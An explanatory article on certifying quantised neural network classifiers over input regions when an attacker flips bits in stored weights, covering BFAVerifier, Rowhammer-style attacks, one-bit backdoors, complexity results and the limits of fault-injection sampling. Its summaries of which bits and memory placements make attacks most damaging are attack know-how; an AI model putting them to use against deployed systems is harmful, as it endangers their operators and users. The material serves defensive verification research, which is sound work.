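# Certifying a neural network over a region of inputs when an attacker can corrupt its weights

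## What does it mean to be robust over a region when the weights can be corrupted?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. The class depends on the input and on the network's parameters, which are the weights and biases set during training and stored in memory while the network is in use. Small changes to an input can change the class, so some researchers in formal verification try to prove that a given network returns the same class for every input in some neighbourhood. Such a proof, called a certificate, normally assumes that the parameters in memory are the ones that were verified.

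If an attacker flips a few bits in the memory that stores a network's weights, the network that runs computes a slightly different function from the one that was certified. A stronger guarantee would cover every combination of an input in the region and a corruption the attacker can make. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented BFAVerifier in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. They describe it as the first tool that can prove or refute such a guarantee for networks with integer weights.

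### How memory holds a network

The networks considered here are feedforward, so values pass through them layer by layer from input to output. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b takes a vector h and outputs ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the prediction is wrong when the margin is negative.

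Training usually produces parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A quantised network stores each of them as a small integer of Q bits (4 or 8 in what follows), together with one step size Δ for the whole layer. Zhang and colleagues use this scheme:

Δ = (largest absolute parameter in the layer) / (2^(Q−1) − 1)

stored integer = parameter / Δ, rounded to the nearest whole number

When the network runs, the processor multiplies the integer by Δ to recover an approximation of the original parameter and does the remaining arithmetic in floating point.

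Memory holds the integer in two's complement, the usual binary code for signed integers. Bits v_Q, …, v_1, read from left to right, stand for the number

−2^(Q−1)·v_Q + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1) + … + 2·v_2 + v_1

(Zhang and colleagues omit one term from the printed sum, but their examples follow the full formula.) The leftmost bit is the sign bit, and it is the only one that contributes a negative value. Flipping the bit in position q, counted from the right, changes the integer by 2^(q−1). In an 8-bit weight, that is 1 for the lowest bit, 64 for the seventh and 128 for the sign bit, so flipping the sign bit changes the weight the most. For instance, 01010101 is 85, and flipping its sign bit gives 11010101, which is −43. Because Δ depends on the layer's largest absolute parameter, flipping the sign bit changes an 8-bit weight by 128/127 of that value, however small the weight was before.

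That error is large but bounded. Floating-point storage has no comparable bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single flip in the exponent of a 32-bit number can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2^124. Because errors in quantised weights are bounded, many researchers have treated quantisation as a partial defence, and a proof of safety is a realistic aim for quantised networks.

### Bit-flip attacks

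A bit-flip attack deliberately inverts a few stored bits of a network's parameters to change its behaviour. The best-known physical method is Rowhammer, in which an attacker repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and bits there change. The attacker never writes to the victim's memory. Voltage manipulation and laser pulses can also flip stored bits. Rowhammer also works on the memory of graphics processors. According to *GPUThor* (2026), *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first work to find such flips on NVIDIA A6000 cards and used them to degrade the accuracy of machine-learning models.

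Random bit flips are a poor test of what an attacker can do to a network, because the damage depends heavily on which bits are flipped. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) randomly flipped 100 of the roughly 93 million weight bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then chose bits with a search that ranks them by their effect on the network's error, and 13 flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes.

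Overall accuracy can mislead too, since an attacker may want to change the answer only for some inputs. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, flipped 27 bits in a ResNet-18 so that it classified every image of a hen as a goose but still got 59.35% of the other images right. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, flipped a single bit in a quantised network to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. Their attack succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with no average loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the usual accuracy test would not reveal it.

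These attacks happen after the network has been trained and deployed. The standard assumption, which the *T-BFA* paper spells out, is a white-box attacker who knows the weights and can compute gradients (the rates at which the error changes with each weight) on some test data. This attacker has no access to the training data and cannot alter the inputs. But Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, reduced networks to chance accuracy knowing only their architecture. The attacker's knowledge hardly matters for a certificate, because a proof about every corruption of a given size holds however the attacker chooses the bits.

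### One flip in a small network

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. All biases are zero, and Q is 4. The step size is 0.1 in the hidden layer and 1/7 in the output layer.

| Connection | Trained weight | Stored integer | Bits | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 → hidden 1 | −0.7 | −7 | 1001 | −0.7 |
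| input 2 → hidden 1 | −0.3 | −3 | 1101 | −0.3 |
| input 1 → hidden 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0011 | 0.3 |
| input 2 → hidden 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 0111 | 0.7 |
| hidden 1 → output 1 | −1 | −7 | 1001 | −1 |
| hidden 2 → output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |
| hidden 1 → output 2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0110 | 0.8571 |
| hidden 2 → output 2 | −0.2 | −1 | 1111 | −0.1429 |

(The paper gives the fourth weight as 0.5 in one place, but its own figure and arithmetic need 0.7.)

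For the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron receives −0.7 − 0.3 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The second receives 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two output scores are 0 and −0.1429, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.1429.

Suppose the attacker flips one bit of the last weight in the table, which is stored as 1111. Flipping the sign bit gives 0111, or 7, which changes the weight from −0.1429 to 1. The scores become 0 and 1, the margin drops to −1, and the answer changes to class 2. Flipping any of the other three bits is harmless at this input. The stored value becomes −5, −3 or −2, which lowers the second score and increases the margin.

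### The property to prove

An attack vector is one specific corruption. Zhang and colleagues write it as a set of pairs, each giving a parameter and the bit positions to flip in it. The attacker can corrupt at most m parameters and flip at most n bits in each. With m = n = 2, one attack vector on the small network flips bits 2 and 4 of the first weight, changing it from 1001 (−7) to 0011 (3), and bit 3 of the second, changing it from 1101 (−3) to 1001 (−7).

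By default, Zhang and colleagues set m to 1, so the attacker can corrupt only one parameter, which may be any weight or bias in the network. They chose this limit because Rowhammer gives an attacker incomplete control over how many bits flip and where, and flipping several chosen bits takes a long time and seldom works. The single-bit backdoor of Li et al. fits within the limit. The 2019 attack with 13 flips would generally need a larger m, so it is debatable whether the default represents real attackers well.

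The second ingredient is the input region, a set of inputs that the proof treats together. For images, it is usually every image in which no pixel differs from a given original by more than a radius r. For a system with a few physical inputs, it can be a box that sets a minimum and a maximum for each input. Zhang and colleagues test their tool on networks for a system of this kind, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

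Write N(x; ρ) for the list of scores that the network produces on input x after attack vector ρ has corrupted it. The network has BFA-tolerant robustness (BFA stands for bit-flip attack) for the region I and the class g if

for every attack vector ρ within the limits m and n, and for every x in I: argmax N(x; ρ) = g

where argmax picks out the class with the highest score. Put in terms of the margin, the lowest value over all pairs of an attack vector and an input must not fall below zero. At exactly zero two classes tie, and Zhang and colleagues award the tie to whichever comes first in the list of classes. A single pair (ρ, x) with the wrong answer refutes the property, and such a pair is a counterexample.

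The definition covers only faults in stored parameters, not faults in the values that a network computes as it runs, which attackers have also caused. It extends easily to other properties, such as safety rules or fairness requirements, because any condition on the inputs can replace the region and any condition on the scores can replace "class g".

### Four cases

| | Intact weights | Corrupted weights |
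|---|---|---|
| **One input** | Run the network once and look at the answer. | The class must survive every attack vector at that input. |
| **A region** | The class must be the same for every input in the region (ordinary robustness). | The class must survive every attack vector at every input in the region (BFA-tolerant robustness). |

The bottom-right case includes the other three. Setting m and n to zero gives ordinary robustness, and setting r to zero reduces the region to a single input. For a single input with corrupted weights, there are finitely many attack vectors, so if there are few enough, we can check robustness by running the network once for each. A region is much harder to check because we can't list its inputs and run the network on each one.

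A network can be safe over the whole region with intact weights, and safe at the centre under every corruption, yet fail the fourth case, as the small network shows. Take the box around (1, 1) in which both inputs lie between 0.75 and 1.25. With intact weights, the first hidden neuron is zero throughout the box and the second is at least 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.75/7, or about 0.107, and the box is safe. Suppose the attacker cannot reach the memory that holds the output layer, which rules out the flip in Zhang and colleagues' example. That leaves 16 ways to flip one bit in the four hidden weights, and at (1, 1) the network still outputs class 1 after any one of them.

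One of the 16 nevertheless breaks the property. Flipping the sign bit of the second weight turns 1101 into 0101, so the network uses 0.5 instead of −0.3. At (1, 1), the first hidden neuron now receives −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, which ReLU still cuts to zero, so the scores are unchanged. At (0.75, 1.25), however, the same neuron receives −0.525 + 0.625 = 0.1 and switches on. The second hidden neuron passes on 1.1, the scores are −0.1 and −0.0714, and the answer is class 2. Neither the flip nor the change of input alone changes the answer.

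## Why is a whole region harder to certify than a single input?

Checking one attack vector at one input takes a single run of the corrupted network. The run needs about one multiplication per weight, and its result is exact apart from rounding error. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues test has roughly 110,000 parameters, and a computer can do that many multiplications in a small fraction of a second.

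Checking the same attack vector over a region instead of a single input is a full verification problem. It would still be easy if the network computed a linear function, because the signs of the coefficients would show which corner of a box gives the lowest margin. But a ReLU neuron can be on (passing its value through) for some inputs in the region and off (outputting zero) for others, and the network computes a different linear function for each pattern of on and off neurons. With 300 ReLU neurons, there are up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. Most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small region, which greatly reduces the number of patterns, but more neurons can switch in a larger region.

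Fast verifiers use a relaxation instead of going through the patterns, so they sometimes return "unknown". A region therefore takes more computation per attack vector than a single input does, and the extra computation may not produce an answer.

### One weight and four flips

Consider a network with one input x and the margin

margin = 1 − w·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The region runs from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8. The attacker can change only the weight w, which equals 1. With Q = 4 and a step size of 1, w is stored as 0001, and flipping one bit can change it to any of four other values.

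| Bits in memory | w | Margin at x = 0.5 | Margin at x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 (intact) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0101 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1001 | −7 | 1 | 3.1 |

At the centre of the region the neuron outputs zero, so w doesn't affect the margin and every flip is harmless. At x = 0.8 the neuron outputs 0.3, and flipping the third bit, which changes w to 5, makes the margin negative. With w = 5 the margin is 1 − 5(x − 0.5) once the neuron is on, which is below zero for every x above 0.7. The intact network would pass an ordinary robustness check because its margin is at least 0.7 everywhere in the region. It would also pass a test of all four flips at the centre.

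The size of a flip is a poor predictor of its harm here. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by 8, twice as much as flipping the third bit, yet it raises the margin. The gradient at the centre is also a poor predictor. The margin changes with w at the rate −ReLU(x − 0.5), which is zero at x = 0.5, so a search that ranks bits by gradient, like the one Rakin, He and Fan used, would give w's bits a score of zero if it used only that input.

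Now add a mirror image of the neuron, with its own weight v = 1:

margin = 1 − w·ReLU(x − 0.5) − v·ReLU(0.5 − x)

Flipping the third bit of w makes the network fail on inputs above 0.7, and flipping the third bit of v makes it fail on inputs below 0.3, so no single input reveals both weaknesses. Someone who tests all eight flips at x = 0.8 will find only the first and may conclude that v needs no protection. Testing them at 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 will reveal neither.

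Testing the two ends of the region is enough in this example, but not in general. Suppose that earlier layers supply ReLU(x − 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) in place of ReLU(x − 0.5), and that there is no mirror neuron. This quantity rises from 0 at x = 0.2 to 0.3 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x = 0.8. With w = 5, the margin is 1 at both ends and −0.5 in the middle. Testing every corner also becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. Each image in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Zhang and colleagues use, has 784 pixels, so a box around one image can have 2^784 corners, or about 10^236.

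### A weight that varies times an input that varies

A verifier can treat the bit flips one at a time. The weights are then constants, so existing methods apply, but the verifier must solve a separate problem for every attack vector, and the number of attack vectors grows quickly with the size of the network. Alternatively, it can let the corrupted weight range over an interval that contains all its possible values and analyse the region once.

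If the input is fixed and only one weight w is corrupted, the neuron that feeds that weight outputs a fixed number h, so the product w·h is linear in w. Over a region of inputs, h varies too, and the product is not linear in w and h together. Suppose w ranges from 1 to 5 and h from 0 to 0.3. A linear function would have the same sum over each pair of opposite corners of this rectangle, but w·h sums to 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 over one pair and 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 over the other. A verifier that works with linear bounds therefore has to enclose the product between a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound.

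The ReLU also needs such bounds, and the weight multiplies their error. In the one-weight example, x − 0.5 runs from −0.3 to 0.3. The tightest straight line above the ReLU on that range equals 0.15 at the centre, where the true output is zero. The true margin at the centre is therefore 1, but the computed bound is 0.85 when w = 1 and 0.25 when w = 5.

Errors of this kind can make a safe network appear unsafe. Suppose two hidden neurons always output the same value h, between 0 and 0.3, and a neuron in the next layer receives w·h from one and −3h from the other. Corruption can move w anywhere from 0 to 3. Since w never exceeds 3, the sum never exceeds zero and the neuron stays off. A relaxation that bounds the two terms separately lets w·h reach 0.9 while 3h is zero, so it computes an upper limit of 0.9 on the neuron's output. If that output enters the margin with weight −2, the computed lower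 bound on the margin drops by 1.8, although the true margin doesn't change. A true margin of 1 then gets a lower bound of −0.8, and w becomes an unknown parameter, meaning that the relaxation could not prove it safe.

In a deeper network, the next layer multiplies the false range by its own weights and adds it to the false ranges of other neurons. More neurons then appear to switch, and each needs its own loose ReLU bound. A wider region worsens this from the first layer on, and Zhang and colleagues could prove fewer parameters safe as they increased the radius.

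### What complexity theory says

Results in complexity theory make it unlikely that any algorithm removes these obstacles for all networks. In this theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any of them. The class co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof.

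For a single input and a fixed limit m on the number of corrupted parameters, certification is efficient in this sense. The number of attack vectors grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, and each needs one run. (If m may grow with the network, the list becomes exponentially long and this argument fails.)

Certifying a region is already hard when the weights are intact. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given set. If that set contains the wrong answers, any such input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves of the proof.

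The first half has to show that every "yes" answer has a short proof. The offending input is a list of real numbers, so it can serve as a short proof only if there is a limit on how many digits those numbers need, and Katz and colleagues gave no such limit. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLU neurons are on and off, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is known, every neuron's value is linear in the input, so finding a suitable input is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. The whole problem can therefore be solved efficiently if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

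The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula holds. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one of its outputs counts the clauses that the choice satisfies. The region contains all values between 0 and 1, so something has to rule out the values in between. Sälzer and Lange add an output for each input x,

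z = ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and they require z = 0. Finding a suitable input now means solving the formula. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons and one output, so shallow networks offer no escape.

Zhang and colleagues extend the result to corrupted weights with a theorem that verifying BFA-tolerance is NP-complete. In the first half of the proof, they guess an input and an attack vector, run the corrupted network and check the result. The printed proof checks that the output condition holds for the guessed pair, but it should check that the condition is violated, because such a pair can only show that the property fails. Strictly speaking, then, the search for a counterexample is in NP, and tolerance itself, which is the complement, is in co-NP. The guessed input is again a list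 of real numbers that may have unlimited length when written out. Sälzer and Lange's repair works here too, with the attack vector and the on/off pattern together serving as the short proof.

To prove hardness, Zhang and colleagues place several copies of a network side by side and require only that at least one give a correct output. Each corrupted parameter can damage at most one copy, so if the attacker corrupts m parameters, m + 1 copies guarantee that one survives. (They use n + 1 copies, which is too few when m exceeds n.) The combined network then tolerates the attack exactly when the original satisfies the property with intact weights, so tolerance is at least as hard to verify as ordinary robustness.

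Anyone can check a counterexample with one run of the network. But unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most theorists doubt, some tolerant networks have no short proof of their tolerance in any proof system.

### Two results for other kinds of arithmetic

Both steps above rely on the number of possible flips being finite. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) considers the case where each parameter can instead take any real value in an interval. Finding a counterexample is then complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class includes NP, and theorists believe it is larger.

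The difficulty comes from multiplying a weight by a neuron's value. If two weights on the same path both vary, the output contains their product, and such products can encode polynomial equations. Wurm's proof holds even with the input fixed and without ReLUs, for networks whose neurons simply output the sum they receive. Ordinary verification of these networks is a single linear program. The problem remains equally hard when the width of the intervals shrinks polynomially as the network grows.

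Wurm concludes that simply adding the weights as variables to the linear encodings used by existing complete verifiers is not enough to certify against parameter faults. Zhang and colleagues can still use such encodings because they list the values that bit flips can produce and use a yes-or-no variable to select one, so the weights are constants for each choice. Wurm's construction also lets many parameters vary at once and uses some of them in two places in the network. He leaves open the case where only one parameter varies, which is closest to the default limit of m = 1.

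The other result concerns networks that also compute in small integers, unlike those that Zhang and colleagues verify. Many devices round every intermediate value to a few bits. This turns the ReLU into a staircase with many small steps, which methods based on linear programs handle badly. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verifying the exact behaviour of these rounded networks is PSPACE-hard when the output conditions use bitwise logic. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes both NP and co-NP, and theorists believe it is larger than either.

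The PSPACE-hardness result depends on letting the bit-width grow, so it does not apply to 8-bit networks. The proof encodes logical formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate, and it packs an entire truth table into a single number. With k "for all" variables, that number has 2^k bits, and the network's description stays short only because it gives the bit-width in binary. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, the search for a counterexample is in NP, because an input is a short list of small integers and one run of the network checks it. Henzinger and colleagues offer their theorem to explain why tools for quantised networks handle smaller networks than tools for idealised ones, but the explanation is incomplete for networks of fixed width.

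These results describe the worst case. Trained networks are not built to encode logical formulas, and a verifier may handle many of them quickly. But under standard assumptions, the theorems rule out a method that is sound, complete and efficient on every network.

### How much of the region fails?

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a region with one misclassified input from a region full of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, argue that in many applications the network almost surely misclassifies some input in the region, so a "no" carries little information. They propose measuring how often the property fails, and note that safety standards for autonomous vehicles specify failure rates for such components.

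Downing, Eiers and colleagues, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, define the measure as

R = (number of inputs in the region that keep the correct class) / (number of inputs in the region)

Quantised inputs make the region finite, so the inputs in it can be counted. The tool VerQ2 follows every path that the ReLU neurons allow through the network and counts the inputs that take each path to the correct class.

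One comparison uses two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. Two of the measurements vary over 33 values each, which gives a region of 1,089 inputs. Both networks fail an ordinary robustness check, but network A misclassifies 12 of the inputs and network B misclassifies 273. The share classified correctly, R, is therefore 0.989 for A and 0.749 for B. Comparing them on a single region can be misleading, because over 11 regions B has the higher average R, 0.954 against 0.904, and A's worst region scores only 0.427.

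An exact count also answers the yes-or-no question, so counting can't be easier than answering it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues count exactly for binarised networks, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1. They translate the network and the region into a decision diagram, from which a program can compute the number of inputs in each class. Their largest networks have 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, while the largest in the BFAVerifier tests have thousands of hidden neurons.

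Both tools change only the input, not the weights. When an attacker can corrupt the weights, there are two shares of the region to measure: the share the attacker can break by choosing a flip before seeing the input, and the share they can break by choosing it afterward. In the network with the mirrored neurons, the flip in w breaks the inputs above 0.7, which make up one sixth of the region, and the flip in v breaks another sixth below 0.3. An attacker who must choose before seeing the input can therefore break at most one sixth of the region, while one who sees the input first can break one third.

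How useful such a share is depends on who controls the input. The standard bit-flip attacker cannot alter inputs, so a flip that affects a millionth of the region may do little harm if real inputs are spread evenly over it. R gives every input the same weight, so it does not account for real inputs that are spread unevenly. If the attacker can also supply the input, the attack needs only one combination of flip and input that makes the network fail, so only the yes-or-no property offers protection.

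## How many corruptions are there, and why can they not be checked one by one?

A network's memory holds finitely many bits, so an attacker bound by the limits m and n has finitely many possible attack vectors. In principle, a verifier could certify a region by checking every one. Whether this is practical depends on how many there are and how long each takes to check.

### Counting the attack vectors

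Suppose a network has K parameters of Q bits each, and the attacker corrupts exactly m of them, flipping between 1 and n bits in each. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to pick b things out of a. There are C(K, m) ways to pick the parameters. Within one parameter there are C(Q, i) ways to flip exactly i bits, so the number of ways to corrupt it is

S = C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n)

The choice made in one parameter doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the total is

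C(K, m) × S^m

Zhang and colleagues give the same formula. The list contains no duplicates, because different bit patterns stand for different integers. The small network from the first section has eight weights and four biases, each stored in 4 bits. An attacker can therefore flip a single bit in 12 × 4 = 48 ways, or one bit in each of two parameters in C(12, 2) × 4² = 1,056 ways.

The formula counts attacks on exactly m parameters, while the definition of an attack vector allows at most m. The full count is the sum of C(K, j) × S^j for j from 1 to m. For the small network with m = 2, that is 1,056 + 48 = 1,104. The extra terms are tiny when K is large, but a verifier can't skip the attacks they count, because a proof that covers every pair of flips doesn't cover each flip on its own. The second flip in a pair may undo the damage of the first.

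The largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full, with every parameter open to attack, has 129,900 parameters by their count. (Its stated layout, five hidden layers of 100 neurons on 784 inputs, would give about 10,000 fewer, which doesn't affect the argument.) The numbers below assume 8 bits per parameter, and the times assume one second per check, purely for illustration.

| Limits | S | Attack vectors | Time at one second each |
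|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, n = 1 | 8 | 1,039,200 | 12 days |
| m = 1, n = 4 | 162 | 21,043,800 | 244 days |
| m = 1, n = 8 | 255 | 33,124,500 | 383 days |
| m = 2, n = 1 | 8 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 17,000 years |
| m = 2, n = 4 | 162 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 7 million years |

These times are for one region. Zhang and colleagues test 60 regions per network, and checking even single flips one by one for all 60 would take almost two years.

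Raising n, the number of bits that can be flipped in each parameter, has a limited effect because an 8-bit parameter has only 255 corrupted values. Raising m, the number of parameters that can be corrupted, from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of possible corruptions by about 520,000. There are roughly 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits to flip among the 93 million weight bits of the ResNet-18 that Rakin, He and Fan attacked.

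### The naive method

Zhang and colleagues compare their tool with a procedure they call the naive method. It applies the first attack vector to the stored integers, which gives an ordinary network with constant weights. An existing verifier then checks whether this network returns the right class throughout the region. The procedure restores the weights and repeats these steps for each remaining attack vector. If every corrupted network passes, the region is certified.

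The verifier is DeepPoly, which encloses each neuron between linear bounds. It is sound but incomplete, so each check ends in "proved" or "unknown", and a single "unknown" leaves the property undecided. A complete verifier would decide such cases, but one check could then take far longer than a second. Checking the networks one by one also wastes computation, because the verifier starts from scratch each time even though, with m = 1, every corrupted network shares all but one of its parameters with the intact one.

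The same list is manageable for a single input, where each entry takes one forward pass of about 130,000 multiplications. At ten billion multiplications per second, a processor would finish the 1,039,200 single flips in about 14 seconds and the 21 million attack vectors with up to four flips in under five minutes. Even the pairs would take only 81 days. *SliceFI* (Meza, 2025) reduces the computation needed to test one flip by storing the expected outputs of each layer in advance.

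### Flipping every bit of a small network

Engineers have long flipped bits deliberately to test how radiation or electrical noise affects a network, a technique called fault injection. On small networks they can try every bit. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, ran exhaustive fault injection on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2. Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, plots the accuracy of three small quantised networks against the position of the single flipped bit.

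Such campaigns can also show how many bits matter. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) examines a network for a chip that must work under radiation a thousand times stronger than in outer space. It uses FKeras, a tool for measuring how sensitive a network is to faults (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024). Flipping any weight bit made the results worse in a small version of the network, but only 6% of the weight bits had this effect in a larger, more accurate version.

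The other 94% still belong on the list, because these tests measure performance only on particular inputs. A flip that passes all of them can still fail elsewhere in the region, as in the one-weight network of the previous section.

In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues call exhaustive fault injection unfeasible for networks with trillions of parameters.

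### Sampling at random

The usual remedy is statistical fault injection, which tests a random sample of faults and estimates the share of all faults that cause an error. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues injected 1.21% of the possible faults in one of their networks and 0.55% in the other, and exhaustive tests confirmed the estimates.

A clean sample gives a precise guarantee. Suppose a tester draws t attack vectors at random, with equal probability, and proves each of them safe over the whole region. If a fraction p of the list is harmful, the chance of t clean draws is (1 − p)^t. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves

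p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/t) ≈ 3/t

After 10,000 clean trials, p is at most 0.0003. With 1,039,200 possible single flips, up to 311 could still break the region. For pairs of flips, the same 10,000 trials are consistent with up to about 160 million harmful pairs.

The tester would need about 3.1 million draws, three times the length of the list, to push the bound below one harmful flip. Even without repeated draws, 95% confidence that no flip is harmful requires checking 95% of the list, because a sample of that size still misses a single harmful flip 5% of the time.

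The bound is even weaker if each trial tests a random flip on one random input instead of verifying the whole region. It then limits only the share of flip-and-input pairs that fail, and a flip that causes failures in a tiny part of the region adds almost nothing to that share.

Published fault-injection campaigns have looser targets than this. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) aims for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, which is about 10,400 flips on a list of 1,039,200. Its method sorts a layer's values into ranges within which a flip has a similar effect, then injects more faults into ranges that are common and hard to predict. For the weights of ResNet8, a small image classifier with floating-point weights, this cut the number of injections from 753,050 to 79,426 and the time from 14.6 hours to 1.5.

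The saving is real when the goal is to estimate a failure rate. But the number of injections in a range is proportional to how often its values occur, so a rare range gets few tests, however damaging its flips are. This makes sense for radiation, which hits bits regardless of their importance. An attacker, however, looks for the most damaging bits, and even if only one flip in a million is harmful, that is enough if the attacker can find it.

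There is good evidence that harmful flips are rare and clustered. The counting formula assumes that every parameter has Q bits, as in the networks that Zhang and colleagues verify. Many deployed quantised networks store their weights in 8 bits but their biases as 32-bit integers. For the network above, this would add just over 1% to the list of single flips, but the added flips can change a parameter by far more. Abumandour and colleagues compared typical bias and weight tensors (stored arrays of parameters) in six quantised image and speech networks. The expected squared change in the scores from a random flip was 65 to 12,000 times as large for the bias tensors as for the weight tensors. In ResNet-18, the median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for a flip in the high-precision parameters and zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

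The 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in those six networks, so random flips usually land in them. In the network with the 99.8% share, 300 random flips have a better than even chance of all landing in 8-bit tensors. Sampling each kind of parameter separately would fix this particular problem, but it requires knowing beforehand where the damage lies. Weights of equal width also differ in how much damage an attack on them can do. For a ResNet-18 trained on small colour images, *SANAI* (2026) scores every weight by estimated attack damage and finds the damage concentrated in the top 1%.

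### Keeping only the likely bits

A tester could instead rank the possible bit flips and test only the most promising. The 2019 search by Rakin and colleagues uses gradients to pick the bit in each layer whose flip is expected to raise the error most. It tries each of these flips separately and records the error on a batch of test data. It then keeps the flip that caused the highest error and starts again. Each round tests one flip per layer, so the 129,900-parameter network needs only a handful of tests per round instead of a million.

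Ranking bits by gradient makes for an efficient attack, since the attacker needs only one set of flips that works. A certificate must limit the harm that every unchecked bit can do, and a ranking doesn't do that. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, while a flip can move an 8-bit weight by 128 steps. The search is also greedy, picking the best next flip without looking ahead. In some of Rakin and colleagues' runs, it flipped the same bit twice, which undid the first flip.

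Other rankings have the same defect. According to *SANAI*, the damage from a flip falls geometrically from the highest bit of a weight to the lowest. Testing only the sign bits would shorten the list eightfold, but it would have missed the harmful flip in the one-weight example, which was in a lower bit. Abumandour and colleagues ranked flips by how many of the network's intermediate values change by more than 10%. This was also unreliable for 8-bit weights, because the rare damaging flips were not consistently the ones that changed the most values.

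Dropping bits that the hardware cannot flip looks safer, because attacks on those bits are impossible. The attack in *DeepHammer* (2020) applies this filter, keeping a candidate bit only if the memory has a cell at the right position within a page (a fixed-size block of memory) that flips in the right direction. Abumandour and colleagues cite a survey of 40 memory modules with a median of 33 flippable bits per million. At that density, only about 34 of the network's 1,039,200 bits would sit on a flippable cell at any one time. A verifier that took one second per check could cover all 34 single flips and 561 pairs in ten minutes.

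The attacker may, however, be able to choose where in memory the network goes. One gibibyte of such memory holds about 283,000 flippable cells. A page has 32,768 bit positions, so if the cells are spread evenly across memory, each position has eight or nine flippable cells. Even if only half of those flip in the needed direction, more than 98% of the network's bits can each be flipped under some placement. The shorter list is therefore valid only if the memory chip is known and the network always sits at the same addresses.

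### Is the full list really out of reach?

The checks are independent of one another, so a hundred processors would cut the time needed to check all single flips from 12 days to about three hours. Zhang and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to work through the whole list when the property covers a region, but that is too strong for their default of m = 1.

One second per check is also a cautious figure. The total time they report for the naive method on 8-bit networks averages about 13 milliseconds per check on one graphics processor, assuming that the method ran every check on its list. At that rate, the 129,900-parameter network would need about four hours for single flips and just over three days for up to four flips in one parameter. These estimates are rough because the average covers networks of very different sizes. They ran the naive method only on samples of each network's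 parameters, including 1,110 from this network.

To see where enumeration stops being affordable, suppose a tester has a hundred processors for 30 days. The largest 8-bit network whose list they could finish, for one region, would have about this many parameters:

| Limits | At one second per check | At 13 milliseconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1, n = 1 | 32 million | 2.4 billion |
| m = 1, n = 4 | 1.6 million | 120 million |
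| m = 2, n = 1 | 2,800 | 25,000 |
| m = 2, n = 4 | 140 | 1,200 |
| m = 3, n = 1 | 145 | 610 |

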